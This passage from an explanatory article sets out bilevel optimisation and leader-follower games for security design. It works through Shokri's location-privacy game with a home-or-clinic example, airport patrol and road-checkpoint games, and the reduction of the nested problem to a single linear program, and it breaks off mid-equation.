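# Why Defences and Attacks Cannot Be Searched Pair by Pair, and How Bilevel Optimisation Replaces the Search

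## A defender who commits and an attacker who adapts

Bilevel optimisation is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with choices whose outcome depends on someone else's reply. One party moves first, a second party sees the move and makes the reply that suits it best, and the first party looks for the move that leaves it best off after that reply. A motorway agency faces this problem when it sets tolls, because drivers pick their routes after seeing the tolls. So does anyone who designs a protection that other people will study and try to defeat, such as a privacy tool that blurs a phone's location, a patrol schedule for an airport, or a spam filter.

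In these security problems, the defender designs the protection and the attacker tries to defeat it. The defender wants the protection that does best against the attack tailored to it. Finding it by direct search would mean listing every protection she could build, pairing each with every possible attack, and comparing the results. In *Privacy Games*, a paper on hiding personal data from online services, Shokri (2014) calls enumerating "all pairs of user-attacker mechanisms" infeasible, though he doesn't give a count. He instead models the problem as a game in which the user leads and the attacker follows, and solves that game.

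### One user, two places

In a small example, a phone user is at home with probability 0.6 and at a clinic with probability 0.4 whenever an app asks for her location. Her phone reports one of the two places, but not necessarily the true one. The company behind the app, or someone eavesdropping on the connection, wants to know where she really is.

Her *mechanism* is the rule the phone uses to turn a true place into a reported one. One mechanism is to always report the true place, which is a *pure strategy* because it leaves nothing to chance. Another is to toss a coin at the clinic and report home if it lands heads. This is a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over definite choices. Shokri writes a mechanism as p(o|s), the probability of showing the observation o when the secret is s, and in a pure strategy each of these probabilities is 0 or 1.

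An *attack* is a rule q(ŝ|o) that turns what the attacker observes, o, into a guess ŝ at the secret. The *best response* to a mechanism is the attack that serves the attacker best against it. For example, the best response to a phone that always sends true reports is to believe every report.

Two numbers describe the outcome: privacy, which is the attacker's chance of guessing wrong, and quality loss, which is the chance that the report is false, since a false location makes the app less useful. Both are simple cases of more flexible measures. *Protecting Location Privacy* (Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues, 2012) measures privacy as the expected distance between the attacker's guess and the truth, and lets the user define distance. If the distance is 1 for any wrong guess and 0 for a right one, privacy is the attacker's chance of error. A user who objects even to being placed a few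 streets from the clinic would measure distance in kilometres. Quality loss also depends on the app. A weather forecast is equally good for any reported place in the right city, while an error of two kilometres can ruin a search for nearby restaurants.

Shokri and colleagues set the game out in steps. The user's true location is drawn at random. Her phone applies the mechanism and sends a report. The attacker sees the report, guesses her location, and pays her an amount equal to his error. (The payment is a bookkeeping device that counts the attacker's error as the user's gain.) The attacker knows the mechanism, including all its probabilities, and the user's habits, here the 0.6 and the 0.4, but he doesn't know her true location.

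### Designing against one fixed attack

Suppose the user designs her mechanism against an attacker who believes every report. Her best choice is to always report the other place, which makes the attacker wrong every time and gives privacy its maximum value of 1. But an attacker who knows this rule always infers her true place. Privacy is then 0, as it would be if the phone reported her true place, but now every report is also false.

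The table gives the attacker's chance of error for this mechanism and three others, each of which lies equally often at both places.

| Mechanism | Cost | Error if he believes reports | Error if he reverses reports | Error if he always guesses home | Privacy against the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| False one time in four | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
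| False three times in four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Always false | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the phone lies one time in four, the probability that the user is at home and the phone reports "home" is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The probability that the user is at the clinic and the phone reports "home" is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, so the attacker does best to guess home. For the report "clinic", the probabilities are 0.30 for a user at the clinic and 0.15 for a user at home, so he guesses clinic. He is wrong with probability 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. Lying three times in four triples the number of false reports but gives no more privacy, because the attacker reverses each report. A designer who considered only an attacker who believes every report would have ranked the phone that lies more often well ahead.

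A fixed attack can also mislead in the opposite direction. Every mechanism scores 0.4 against an attacker who ignores the reports and always guesses home. Telling the truth, which sacrifices no accuracy, then looks as good as any other mechanism, even though it gives no protection against an attacker who reads the reports.

The general reason fits on one line. For any mechanism p and any particular attack q₀,

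min over all q of Privacy(p, q) ≤ Privacy(p, q₀).

The score against one chosen attack is therefore only an upper bound on the privacy the user will get. A designer who maximises that score raises the bound, but may not improve the user's actual privacy. Shokri calls design against a fixed attack "always suboptimal". "Always" is perhaps slightly too strong, since a designer might find a good mechanism by luck, but she could not tell from her calculation that she had.

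All this assumes that the attacker knows the mechanism. The assumption is cautious because an attacker who knows less, or reasons badly, will make an error at least as large as the one calculated. The opposite assumption is risky. Shokri and colleagues complained that evaluations of earlier location-privacy tools usually disregarded what an attacker might know about the user's habits and the tool's algorithm, and so overstated the protection.

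Designing against the best response covers every way of using the information available to the attacker in the model, but it does not cover information from elsewhere. Somebody who watched the user walk into the clinic knows she is there without her phone's report. Shokri concedes that no mechanism can guarantee this kind of privacy against an attacker with arbitrary knowledge.

### Leader-follower games

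In a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before replying. It is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described such a game between two firms selling the same good at a price that falls as total output rises. Salas (2025) works through the model algebraically in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*. As a numerical example, suppose the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units made. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm moves first and knows how the other will respond to any quantity, it makes 6 units and earns 18, while the other's best response is to make 3 units and earn 9.

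Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives two conditions for a Stackelberg game. The leader must be unable to go back on her commitment, and the follower must see it before he moves. He illustrates the value of commitment with a game in which the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
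| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Up, which pays her more whatever the follower does. He foresees this and plays Left, and each gets 1. If she can commit to Down, he plays Right and she gets 2. She does even better by committing to a mixed strategy. If she plays Up 49 per cent of the time and Down 51 per cent, Right is still his better reply, and she gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average. As the two probabilities approach 50 per cent, her average payoff approaches 2.5.

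The follower can know the coin's odds, but the gain disappears if he sees how it fell before he replies. He would then be answering a plain Up or a plain Down, and she could never expect more than 2. Most of the security literature uses *strategy* to mean the odds. In the model of *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019), for instance, the follower observes the leader's mixed strategy but not the action she draws from it. Similarly, the attacker in the location example knows that the phone reports a false location one time in four, but he cannot tell whether the current report is false.

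Patrol planning has this structure too. Guards who cannot cover every terminal can vary their rounds at random, and an attacker who watches for long enough learns how likely each round is but not which one the guards will make tomorrow. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) explains that such models assume security forces commit to a randomised strategy and their adversaries choose a best response after surveillance. The paper also raises the concern that a defender may not know how well the attacker can watch. A phone commits to its strategy by running its software, but a police force has to convince attackers that it will keep to its own. The usual justification, given by Conitzer in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), is that a defender can build a reputation for playing a particular mixed strategy.

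In machine learning, the defender trains a model and the attacker then looks for inputs that the model gets wrong. Similarly, a spammer rewrites messages until they pass a filter that the defender has already committed to. Shokri relates spam detection, patrols and adversarial machine learning to the privacy problem.

These games differ in how far the two sides' interests conflict. In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The location game is zero-sum if the user cares only about the attacker's error, because his loss is then her gain. In a *general-sum game*, the payoffs need not cancel. In Conitzer's table, for example, both players prefer Up and Left, where each gets 1, to Down and Left, where each gets 0. The same privacy problem can be modelled as either kind of game. Shokri and colleagues maximised privacy while limiting the loss of service quality, which made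 their game zero-sum. Two years later, Shokri minimised the user's loss while requiring a minimum level of privacy. That game is general-sum because the attacker has no interest in her loss.

### The bilevel program

Before the general definition, we need the *linear program*, which is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints. For example, a bakery might earn a fixed amount on each loaf and each cake, and want the most profitable mix it can make with limited flour and oven time. Linear programs matter because computers can solve them in polynomial time, which means the work grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially, as it does with the obvious methods for many other problems.

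In the location problem, the attacker can find his best response by solving a linear program, because once the mechanism is fixed, his expected error is a sum of his guessing probabilities, each multiplied by a known number. The user's problem is also linear once the attack is fixed. But to choose a mechanism, she needs to know the best attack on it, and that attack depends on the mechanism. Shokri calls this a "dependency loop".

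A *bilevel program* expresses the loop by placing one optimisation problem among the constraints of another. In the form that Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2026), in *Linear and Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization*, use, it reads:

minimise F(x, y) over x and y,
subject to G(x, y) ≥ 0 and y ∈ S(x),

where S(x) is the set of all y that minimise f(x, y) subject to g(x, y) ≥ 0.

The leader chooses x to minimise F and the follower chooses y to minimise f, subject to the constraints G and g respectively. S(x) is the set of the follower's best responses to x. In the toll problem, x is the list of tolls, y is the drivers' routes, F is the negative of the agency's revenue, and f is what the journey costs the drivers. In Shokri's version of the location problem, x is the mechanism, y is the attack, F is the chance of a false report, and f is the attacker's chance of error. G requires this error to reach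 the level of privacy the user asked for. Beck and colleagues trace the formulation to a 1973 paper by Bracken and McGill on the cheapest mix of weapons for a military purpose.

When S(x) contains several best responses, we must specify which one the follower picks. The form above is the *optimistic* one, in which he breaks ties in the leader's favour; in the *pessimistic* form he breaks them against her. The choice can matter a good deal. At exactly even odds in Conitzer's game, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 if he plays Right but only 0.5 if he plays Left. The problem extends beyond this game. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that if the follower's payoffs in a finite game are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, her best optimistic commitment is, with probability one, either pure or else mixed and unstable. Ties do no harm in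 a zero-sum game, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. They also do no harm in the location problem, where every best response leaves the attacker with the same error and the user with the same loss.

A bilevel program doesn't require a real follower. Salas points out that one can read it as the leader's problem alone, with the lower level as her model of how somebody would react. This reading suits privacy well because the attacker in Shokri's game is a hypothetical opponent whose aims the user assumes to be directly opposed to her privacy.

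The formulation removes the need to pair mechanisms with attacks, because it evaluates each mechanism against the attacker's best response to it. The remaining problem can still be hard to solve. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025), which covers border security and the protection of critical infrastructure, describes bilevel problems as NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The home-or-clinic problem is an exception because it reduces to a single linear program.

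## How many defender-attacker pairs there are

Shokri calls it infeasible to enumerate all defender-attacker pairs. Suppose both sides use pure strategies, and there are n secrets and n possible reports. A deterministic mechanism assigns one of the n reports to each secret, so there are nⁿ mechanisms. A deterministic attack guesses one of the n secrets for each report, so there are also nⁿ attacks. Together they form n²ⁿ pairs.

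| Places | Deterministic mechanisms | Mechanism-attack pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 30 | 2 × 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁸⁸ |
| 300 | 10⁷⁴³ | 2 × 10¹⁴⁸⁶ |

The last two rows are the sizes of published location studies. Shokri divided an area of 15 by 8 kilometres into 300 cells (20 × 15), and each cell was both a possible secret and a possible report. The 2012 study also had 300 regions, but Shokri and colleagues built each user's profile from the 30 most popular ones, because many users rarely or never visited the others. Even with 30 places, a computer that checked 10¹⁸ pairs a second, roughly the rate at which the fastest supercomputers perform arithmetic operations, would need about 10⁵³ times the age of the universe to check them all.

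The numbers grow even faster if the phone can blur a location as well as replace it. Shokri's model allows a report to be a set of places, such as a whole district. With n places and m possible reports, there are mⁿ mechanisms and nᵐ attacks. Thirty places form about a billion sets, so there are about 10²⁷¹ mechanisms, and the number of attacks has about 1.6 billion digits.

### The sixteen pairs of the home-or-clinic example

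With two places, and the user at home with probability 0.6 as before, the list is short enough to write out. Each of the four middle columns below gives the attacker's chance of error when using one attack against each mechanism. The last column gives the lowest error in the row, which is the privacy the user can count on.

| Mechanism | Cost | Believes reports | Reverses reports | Always guesses home | Always guesses clinic | Privacy |
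|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the true place | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Always report home | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always report the clinic | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always report the other place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Suppose the user wants the attacker to be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. Two of the four mechanisms meet this requirement. Of those two, the one that always reports home has the lower quality loss, at 0.4.

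A phone that reports a false location three times in ten, wherever she is, does better. The attacker's best strategy is still to believe each report, as it was when the phone gave a false location one time in four. He is therefore wrong 30 per cent of the time, as required, and the loss is only 0.3. So even a complete list of the pure pairs can omit the best mechanism. The deterministic mechanisms in this example offer two levels of privacy, 0 and 0.4, and a user who would be content with 0.1 still has to accept the loss that comes with 0.4.

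Limiting the attacker to pure strategies, however, does not increase his expected error. If he chose his guess at random after seeing a report, his expected error would be an average of the errors of the individual guesses. An average is never lower than its smallest term, so he does at least as well by always making the best single guess. Shokri proves this for any number of places and any measure of distance.

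### Randomised mechanisms and the price of a grid

The user therefore has to consider randomised mechanisms, of which there are infinitely many, because each probability can take any value between 0 and 1. She could make the list finite by allowing only multiples of 0.1. With three places, she would divide ten tenths among three possible reports for each true place. There are 66 ways to do this for each place, so there are 66³ = 287,496 mechanisms. If the attacker's probabilities lie on the same grid, there are about 8 × 10¹⁰ pairs. It is enough to consider only the 27 deterministic attacks, which reduces the number of pairs to fewer than 8 million.

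That is manageable only because there are three places and the grid is coarse. Steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1 raise the number of mechanisms from 287,496 to about 1.4 × 10¹¹. With 30 places and steps of 0.1, there are about 10²⁶⁴ mechanisms, before counting any attacks.

A grid can also miss the best mechanism. In the home-or-clinic example, steps of 0.1 leave 121 mechanisms, and the share of false reports under each is a multiple of 0.02. Suppose the user wants the attacker to be wrong 25 per cent of the time, with as few false reports as possible. An attacker who believes every report is wrong exactly when the report is false, so privacy can never exceed the share of false reports, and that share must be at least 0.25. The lowest share on the grid that meets the target is 0.26. The phone that sends a false report one time in four meets it with 0.25, but is not on the grid. The difference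 is small here, and a finer grid would reduce it but lengthen the list.

### Patrols, attacker types and roads

In patrol problems, the defender's pure strategies are the ways of assigning guards to targets, and some problems have few of them. Los Angeles International Airport has used a program called ARMOR since 2007 to randomise its vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) defines the police's options as all possible combinations of roads for checkpoints. Ten roads and two checkpoints, for example, would give 45 combinations. The attacker would have 11 options, which are to choose one of the ten roads or stay away, so there would be 45 × 11 = 495 pairs.

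The dog patrols had a longer list of possible assignments, but it was still short enough to write out. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives roughly 800 assignments, and exactly 784 in a test with six dog units and eight terminals. The paper doesn't break down the 784, but there are 28 ways to choose six terminals out of eight, and 784 is 28 × 28, so the list may cover two patrol periods. A general-purpose solver that worked through the full list found the best randomised schedule in 0.94 seconds.

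The same paper shows how quickly listing becomes impractical. Its two other realistic tests concern air marshals, the armed officers on some American passenger flights. The solver took about five seconds with some 6,000 possible schedules. With some 85,000, it used up the machine's two gigabytes of memory after seven minutes. A modern computer could handle more schedules, but not many more guards or targets. There are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to assign 10 guards to 100 targets, and an eleventh guard multiplies this number by about eight. A table with one payoff for each assignment and each target would take up roughly 14 million gigabytes.

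Uncertainty about the attacker has a similar effect. The airport police might face a terrorist, a drug smuggler or a petty criminal, each with different aims. The older method merges these *attacker types* into one attacker whose strategy, a joint reply, specifies what every type would do. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with two types that have two actions each, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 joint replies. L types with Q actions each have Qᴸ joint replies, so ten types with ten actions each have ten billion.

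On a road network, even a single type of attacker has many options. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) studies police who place checkpoints on streets and an attacker who chooses a route to a target. The problem comes from Mumbai, where police began to set up checkpoints after the 2008 attacks. The paper counts about 2 billion ways to place five checkpoints and about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ routes that never pass through the same junction twice.

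These figures describe an abstract network of 20 junctions, not Mumbai. A road joins every pair of junctions, making 190 roads in all. The route count appears to include every choice of start and finish. Such a network has about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ routes between a given start and target, and there are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the two ends. Multiplying the two numbers gives 6.6 × 10¹⁸. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe repeat the figure for the same network, rounded to 10¹⁸, in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*.

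A simplified map of southern Mumbai has about 250 junctions and 600 streets, and the full city map has 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets. Neither paper gives the number of routes through them. A real junction joins only a few streets, so the figure for 20 fully connected junctions can't simply be scaled up, but Mumbai's count is almost certainly higher than that figure. A square grid of 10 by 10 junctions, much smaller than southern Mumbai, already has about 4 × 10¹⁹ routes from one corner to the opposite one.

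### Large search spaces and hard problems

There are too many pairs to list, but that alone doesn't make the best defence hard to find. A computer can put 300 names in alphabetical order almost instantly, even though there are about 3 × 10⁶¹⁴ ways to order them, because it doesn't have to check most of the orderings. The difficulty of finding the best defence depends on whether the problem has a structure that allows a similar shortcut.

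The attacker's side of the location problem does. For a fixed mechanism, his expected error is a sum with one term for each report, and his guess after one report has no effect on the other terms. He can therefore choose the best guess for each report separately:

Privacy = Σₒ min over ŝ of Σₛ π(s) · p(o|s) · d(ŝ, s),

where π(s) is the probability of the secret s and d(ŝ, s) is the error of guessing ŝ when the truth is s. There are n reports, n guesses to try for each, and n secrets to add up for each guess, so the calculation takes about n³ steps. That is 27,000 steps for 30 places and 27 million for 300, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. If all wrong guesses count equally, n² steps are enough, because the attacker only has to pick the likeliest secret for each report.

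It is therefore enough to list the mechanisms and calculate the best attack on each, so the number of pairs overstates how much must be searched. But there are still too many mechanisms to list. With 30 places, there are 2 × 10⁴⁴ deterministic mechanisms and infinitely many randomised ones.

The user can't split her own problem in the same way. If her phone starts reporting "home" from the clinic, the attacker may change his guess for that report, which affects her privacy at every other place from which the phone reports "home". She therefore has to choose all the probabilities together. For 300 places there are 90,000 of them, far fewer than 10⁷⁴³, and a linear program can choose them without listing any mechanisms.

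Two problems with equally large search spaces can differ in difficulty. If a defender faces 30 attacker types with 30 actions each, the types have 30³⁰ joint replies, exactly as many as there are deterministic attacks in the location problem with 30 places. As in the location problem, the best joint reply can be found one part at a time, because each type can choose its best action without regard to the others. Yet the location problem reduces to a linear program, while finding the defender's best commitment against several types is NP-hard in general.

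Even for the NP-hard problem, the count is a poor guide to how long a solution takes in practice. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) compared ways of planning patrols that protect houses from several types of robber. An older method solved one linear program for each joint reply. With four houses and a half-hour limit, it could handle five types (4⁵ = 1,024 joint replies) but not six (4,096). The paper's new method keeps the types separate and needs one yes-or-no variable for each action of each type. It solved the problem with 14 types, which has about 268 million joint replies, within 400 seconds using 56 of these variables. In the worst case it would still have to examine every joint reply, but solvers can usually discard large groups of replies at once by proving that none of them leads to the best solution.

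Patrols can involve even larger numbers. There are about 5 × 10⁶¹ ways to assign 25 guards to 3,000 targets (the 2009 paper by Kiekintveld and colleagues gives roughly 10⁶⁰). One of the paper's methods solved games of this size in 13 minutes, and two others needed only seconds. The payoffs here depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it is guarded. The methods can therefore work with 3,000 probabilities, one for each target, and don't need the assignments until the end.

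The problem is harder on road networks. An attacker looking for the best route past randomly placed checkpoints can't choose each street separately, because a single checkpoint anywhere along the way stops him. The 2011 paper by Jain and colleagues shows that finding the best reply is NP-hard for both sides. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe nevertheless solved the problem for the whole of Mumbai, with a method that adds routes and checkpoint placements to a short list only as needed. But *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* reports that solvers for networks with tens of thousands of streets can take days or more when the inputs change, because they do not fundamentally overcome the exponential growth in the number of strategies.

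## Turning two nested problems into one linear program

Unlike the road-network problem, the location problem can be reduced to a single linear program. Shokri proves that this program can choose the user's whole mechanism while accounting for the attacker's best response. He starts with two linear programs, one for the user and one for the attacker, and then removes the attacker's.

### Two problems that need each other's solution

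Shokri's user wants to lose as little service quality as possible while keeping a required level of privacy, dₘ. Let c(o, s) be the quality she loses when the phone reports o and the truth is s. In the home-or-clinic example, c is 1 for a false report and 0 for a true one. Her problem is to

minimise Σ π(s) · p(o|s) · c(o, s) over all mechanisms p,
subject to Σ π(s) · p(o|s) · q\*(ŝ|o) · d(ŝ, s) ≥ dₘ.

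The sums run over all secrets s, all reports o and, in the constraint, all guesses ŝ. The left side of the constraint is the attacker's expected error under q\*, his best response to p. He finds q\* by solving a problem of his own:

minimise Σ π(s) · p(o|s) · q(ŝ|o) · d(ŝ, s) over all attacks q.

Both sides choose probabilities, so none can be negative. The user's probabilities must add up to 1 for each secret, and the attacker's must add up to 1 for each report.

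Each problem is linear on its own, but the user needs q\* to write down her constraint, and q\* depends on the mechanism she is still looking for. Optimising the mechanism and the attack in turn doesn't always lead to a solution. Suppose the user in the home-or-clinic example cares only about privacy. If the attacker believes every report, she always reports the place where she isn't. He then reverses every report, so she switches to telling the truth, he goes back to believing her, and the cycle repeats.

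### One minimum for each report

The way out begins with the attacker's error on a single report. Let

E(o, ŝ) = Σₛ π(s) · p(o|s) · d(ŝ, s).

This is the amount that report o adds to his expected error if he always answers it with the guess ŝ. It is a linear function of the user's probabilities. Since the attacker gains nothing by randomising and can choose the best guess for each report separately, the user's privacy is

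Privacy(p) = Σₒ min over ŝ of E(o, ŝ).

The attack q no longer appears in the user's constraint, but the minimum that replaced it is not a linear function. She could replace the minimum with one constraint for each deterministic attack, requiring the attacker's error under that attack to be at least dₘ. Each constraint is linear in p, and together they ensure that the error is at least dₘ under the best attack. But for 300 places she would need about 10⁷⁴³ constraints.

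Shokri instead gives each report a new variable, x(o), and requires that

x(o) ≤ E(o, ŝ) for every report o and every guess ŝ, and
Σₒ x(o) ≥ dₘ.

The objective and constraints are all linear. He states in Theorem 1 of his paper that the mechanism that minimises the objective under these constraints is the user's best mechanism against an attacker who responds optimally.

### Why the replacement is exact

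The proof must show that a mechanism meets the new constraints exactly when it meets the old one. Take a mechanism that gives the user at least dₘ of privacy. Set each x(o) to the smallest error E(o, ŝ) for report o. Then each x(o) is at most every error for its report, and the x(o) add up to Privacy(p), which is at least dₘ. So the mechanism meets the new constraints.

In the other direction, take any mechanism p and any numbers x(o) that meet the new constraints. Each x(o) is no larger than any of the errors for its report, so it is no larger than the smallest. Hence

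dₘ ≤ Σₒ x(o) ≤ Σₒ min over ŝ of E(o, ŝ) = Privacy(p),

and the mechanism gives the required privacy. Both versions of the problem therefore allow the same mechanisms. The quality loss depends on p alone, so the cheapest mechanism is also the same.

Shokri's proof defines x(o) as the minimum and treats the inequalities as equivalent to that definition. They are weaker, since they also allow an x(o) below the minimum, but this does no harm because a lower x(o) only makes it harder to reach dₘ. It would do harm if the user instead had to keep the attacker's error below some limit. She could then set every x(o) to zero and satisfy the constraint with any mechanism, even if the attacker's actual error exceeded the limit.

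### The size of the program

With n places, the program has n² probabilities p(o|s) and n variables x(o). The privacy requirement takes n² + 1 inequalities, one for each pair of a report and a guess, and one for the total. Another n equations make the probabilities for each place add up to 1, and no probability can be negative.

| Places | Variables | Inequalities for privacy | Deterministic attacks |
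|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 30 | 930 | 901 | 2 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 300 | 90,300 | 90,001 | 10⁷⁴³ |

The new variables save nothing when there are only two places, but with 300 places a computer couldn't store the program without them. Even with them, the program is fairly large. Each inequality for a report and a guess involves the probabilities for nearly all the places, so there are about 27 million coefficients in total.

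The size of the linear program also depends on the number of possible reports. With m reports there are m(n + 1) variables, so a phone that could report any subset of 30 places would need about 33 billion. A user who wants to blur her location therefore has to choose a manageable list of districts first.

### Solving the home-or-clinic example

Let a be the probability that the phone reports "clinic" when the user is at home, and b the probability that it reports "home" when she is at the clinic. She is at home with probability 0.6 and wants the attacker to be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. Her program is then to

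minimise 0.6a + 0.4b
subject to x(home) ≤ 0.4b and x(home) ≤ 0.6(1 − a),
x(clinic) ≤ 0.6a and x(clinic) ≤ 0.4(1 − b),
x(home) + x(clinic) ≥ 0.3,

with a and b between 0 and 1. For instance, 0.4b is the attacker's error from answering the report "home" with the guess "home", since he is then wrong whenever the report came from the clinic.

One solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0. The phone always reports "clinic" when the user is at the clinic, and reports "home" or "clinic" with equal probability when she is at home. When it reports "home", the attacker guesses home and is always right. The probability that it reports "clinic" is 0.4 with the user at the clinic and 0.3 with her at home, so the attacker guesses clinic when he sees that report. His overall probability of error is therefore 0.3, which gives the user her 30 per cent, and 30 per cent of the reports are false.

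No mechanism can do it with fewer false reports, because an attacker who trusts every report makes a mistake only when the report is false. The same argument appears in the program, where adding x(home) ≤ 0.4b and x(clinic) ≤ 0.6a gives x(home) + x(clinic) ≤ 0.6a + 0.4b, so the cost can't be less than 0.3.

The solution is not unique, because every mechanism with exactly 30 per cent false reports is optimal here. For example, the phone could give false reports three times in ten wherever the user is, or it could always report correctly at home and give false reports three times in four at the clinic. But these mechanisms protect different things. With the coin-tossing phone, the attacker makes all his mistakes while the user is at home, and he identifies every one of her visits to the clinic. With the phone that gives false reports only at the clinic, he misses three visits out of four.

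A user who cares about hiding her clinic visits has to express this in the distance d. Suppose she counts a missed clinic visit as an error of 2 and keeps the requirement at 0.3, which now applies to the weighted error. The program's only solution is then to tell the truth at home and lie at the clinic 37.5 per cent of the time, with a quality loss of 0.15.

Shokri also lets the user minimise her largest loss at any one place instead of her average loss. To do this, she minimises one extra variable, which must be at least as large as the loss at each place. With the original distance, the only solution is the phone that reports a false location three times in ten at both places.

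Some privacy requirements cannot be met. An attacker can always guess home and be wrong only 40 per cent of the time, so no mechanism can raise his error to 50 per cent. In general, the highest privacy a user can get is the error of an attacker who makes his best guess from her habits alone, and a phone that always reports the same place achieves it.

### The attacker's program and the price of privacy

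The 2012 paper by Shokri and colleagues used the same variables for the zero-sum version of the game. There the user accepts a maximum quality loss, Q, and wants as much privacy as possible:

maximise Σₒ x(o)
subject to x(o) ≤ E(o, ŝ) for every o and ŝ, and
Σ π(s) · p(o|s) · c(o, s) ≤ Q.

Because she maximises the sum, each x(o) rises until it meets the smallest error for its report. The 2014 program swaps the objective and the limit, so the two programs describe the same trade-off. In the example, limiting false reports to 0.3 gives privacy of 0.3, and requiring privacy of 0.3 results in 0.3 in false reports.

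Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program that uses the same numbers but has a variable for each constraint of the original and a constraint for each variable of the original. When the original is a maximisation, every admissible solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the original's objective value. If both programs have admissible solutions, the lowest of these bounds equals the original's maximum, which is called strong duality.

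The dual of the user's program turns out to be a program for the attacker. The variables that belong to the inequalities x(o) ≤ E(o, ŝ) are his guessing probabilities q(ŝ|o). There is also a variable w(s) for each place and a single variable z for the limit on quality loss:

minimise Σₛ π(s) · w(s) + z · Q
subject to w(s) ≥ Σŝ q(ŝ|o) · d(ŝ, s) − z · c(o, s) for every s and o,

where z can't be negative. We can read z as a charge that the user pays for each unit of quality she gives up. Then w(s) is the most she can gain at the place s, whatever she reports, after paying the charge. (The published program has a plus sign in front of the term with z in the constraint. This must be a slip, because a positive z would then only increase the total, and the limit on quality loss would never have any effect.)

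In the example with Q = 0.3, suppose the attacker believes every report and z = 1. A false report brings the user 1 of privacy and a penalty of 1, and a true report brings neither, so w is 0 at both places. The total is z · Q = 0.3. This proves that no phone with at most 30 per cent false reports gives more than 0.3 of privacy, which is the earlier argument in another form.

Economists call a variable like z a shadow price, and Shokri and colleagues describe it as the "exchange rate" between service quality and privacy. In the example, z is 1 while Q is below 0.4, so each extra percentage point of false reports adds one percentage point of privacy. Above 0.4, z is 0 and further false reports add no privacy. With more places and other distances, z can change several times as Q rises. If the user measured privacy in kilometres and z were 4, one more percentage point of false reports would increase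 the attacker's average error by 40 metres. The inverse, 1/z, is the amount of service quality the user gives up for each extra unit of privacy.

### Three ways to remove a lower level

Other bilevel programs need more general tools. In the general form, the leader chooses x, then the follower chooses y to minimise f(x, y) subject to g(x, y) ≥ 0. This x is unrelated to the variables x(o). The set of the follower's best responses to x is S(x). A single-level reformulation replaces the condition that y belongs to S(x) with ordinary constraints.

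The most direct replacement uses the *value function* V(x), the lowest value of f that the follower can reach once the leader has chosen x. A reply y is a best response if it satisfies the follower's constraints and f(x, y) ≤ V(x). *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) traces this reformulation to a 1990 paper by Outrata and describes the reformulation as fully equivalent to the bilevel problem. It needs no assumption about the shape of f or g. However, V usually has no formula, and it tends to have kinks, which many solvers handle badly. Salas considers the use of V still at the research stage. In the location game, V does have a formula, the sum of minimums above, and its kinks are at the mechanisms where the attacker changes his guess.

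The follower must also have a best response. Goerigk, Kurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Connections between Robust and Bilevel Optimization*, give an example in which he often doesn't. A designer wants the smallest x for which −ux ≤ 1 holds for every u strictly between −2 and 2, and the answer is −1/2. In the bilevel version, a follower picks u to make −ux as large as possible. Unless x is 0, he has no best response, because he can always do slightly better by moving u closer to 2 or −2, neither of which is allowed. The bilevel version therefore rules out every x except 0. The attacker in the location game has a finite list of guesses, so one of them is always best.

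If the follower's problem is linear and has a solution, then by duality V(x) equals the best value of his dual program. The leader can then add the dual variables to her own problem and require f(x, y) to be no larger than the dual objective. The same approach works for follower problems that are convex but not linear if they also meet Slater's condition, which requires some reply that satisfies every one of the follower's constraints with room to spare. (A minimisation problem is convex if every point on the line between two admissible points is also admissible, and the objective there is never above the straight line between its values at the two ends.) Beck and colleagues show that when the leader's choice appears in the follower's constraints, the dual objective contains products of her variables and the dual variables, so the problem is no longer linear.

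The third tool is the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions*, or KKT conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at the solution of a well-behaved optimisation problem. They attach a non-negative number, or multiplier, to each of the follower's constraints, much like the price z. No small change in y may improve f once the follower pays these prices, and each constraint must either hold with equality or have a multiplier of zero. For the location attacker, this either-or condition reads

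q(ŝ|o) · (E(o, ŝ) − x(o)) = 0,

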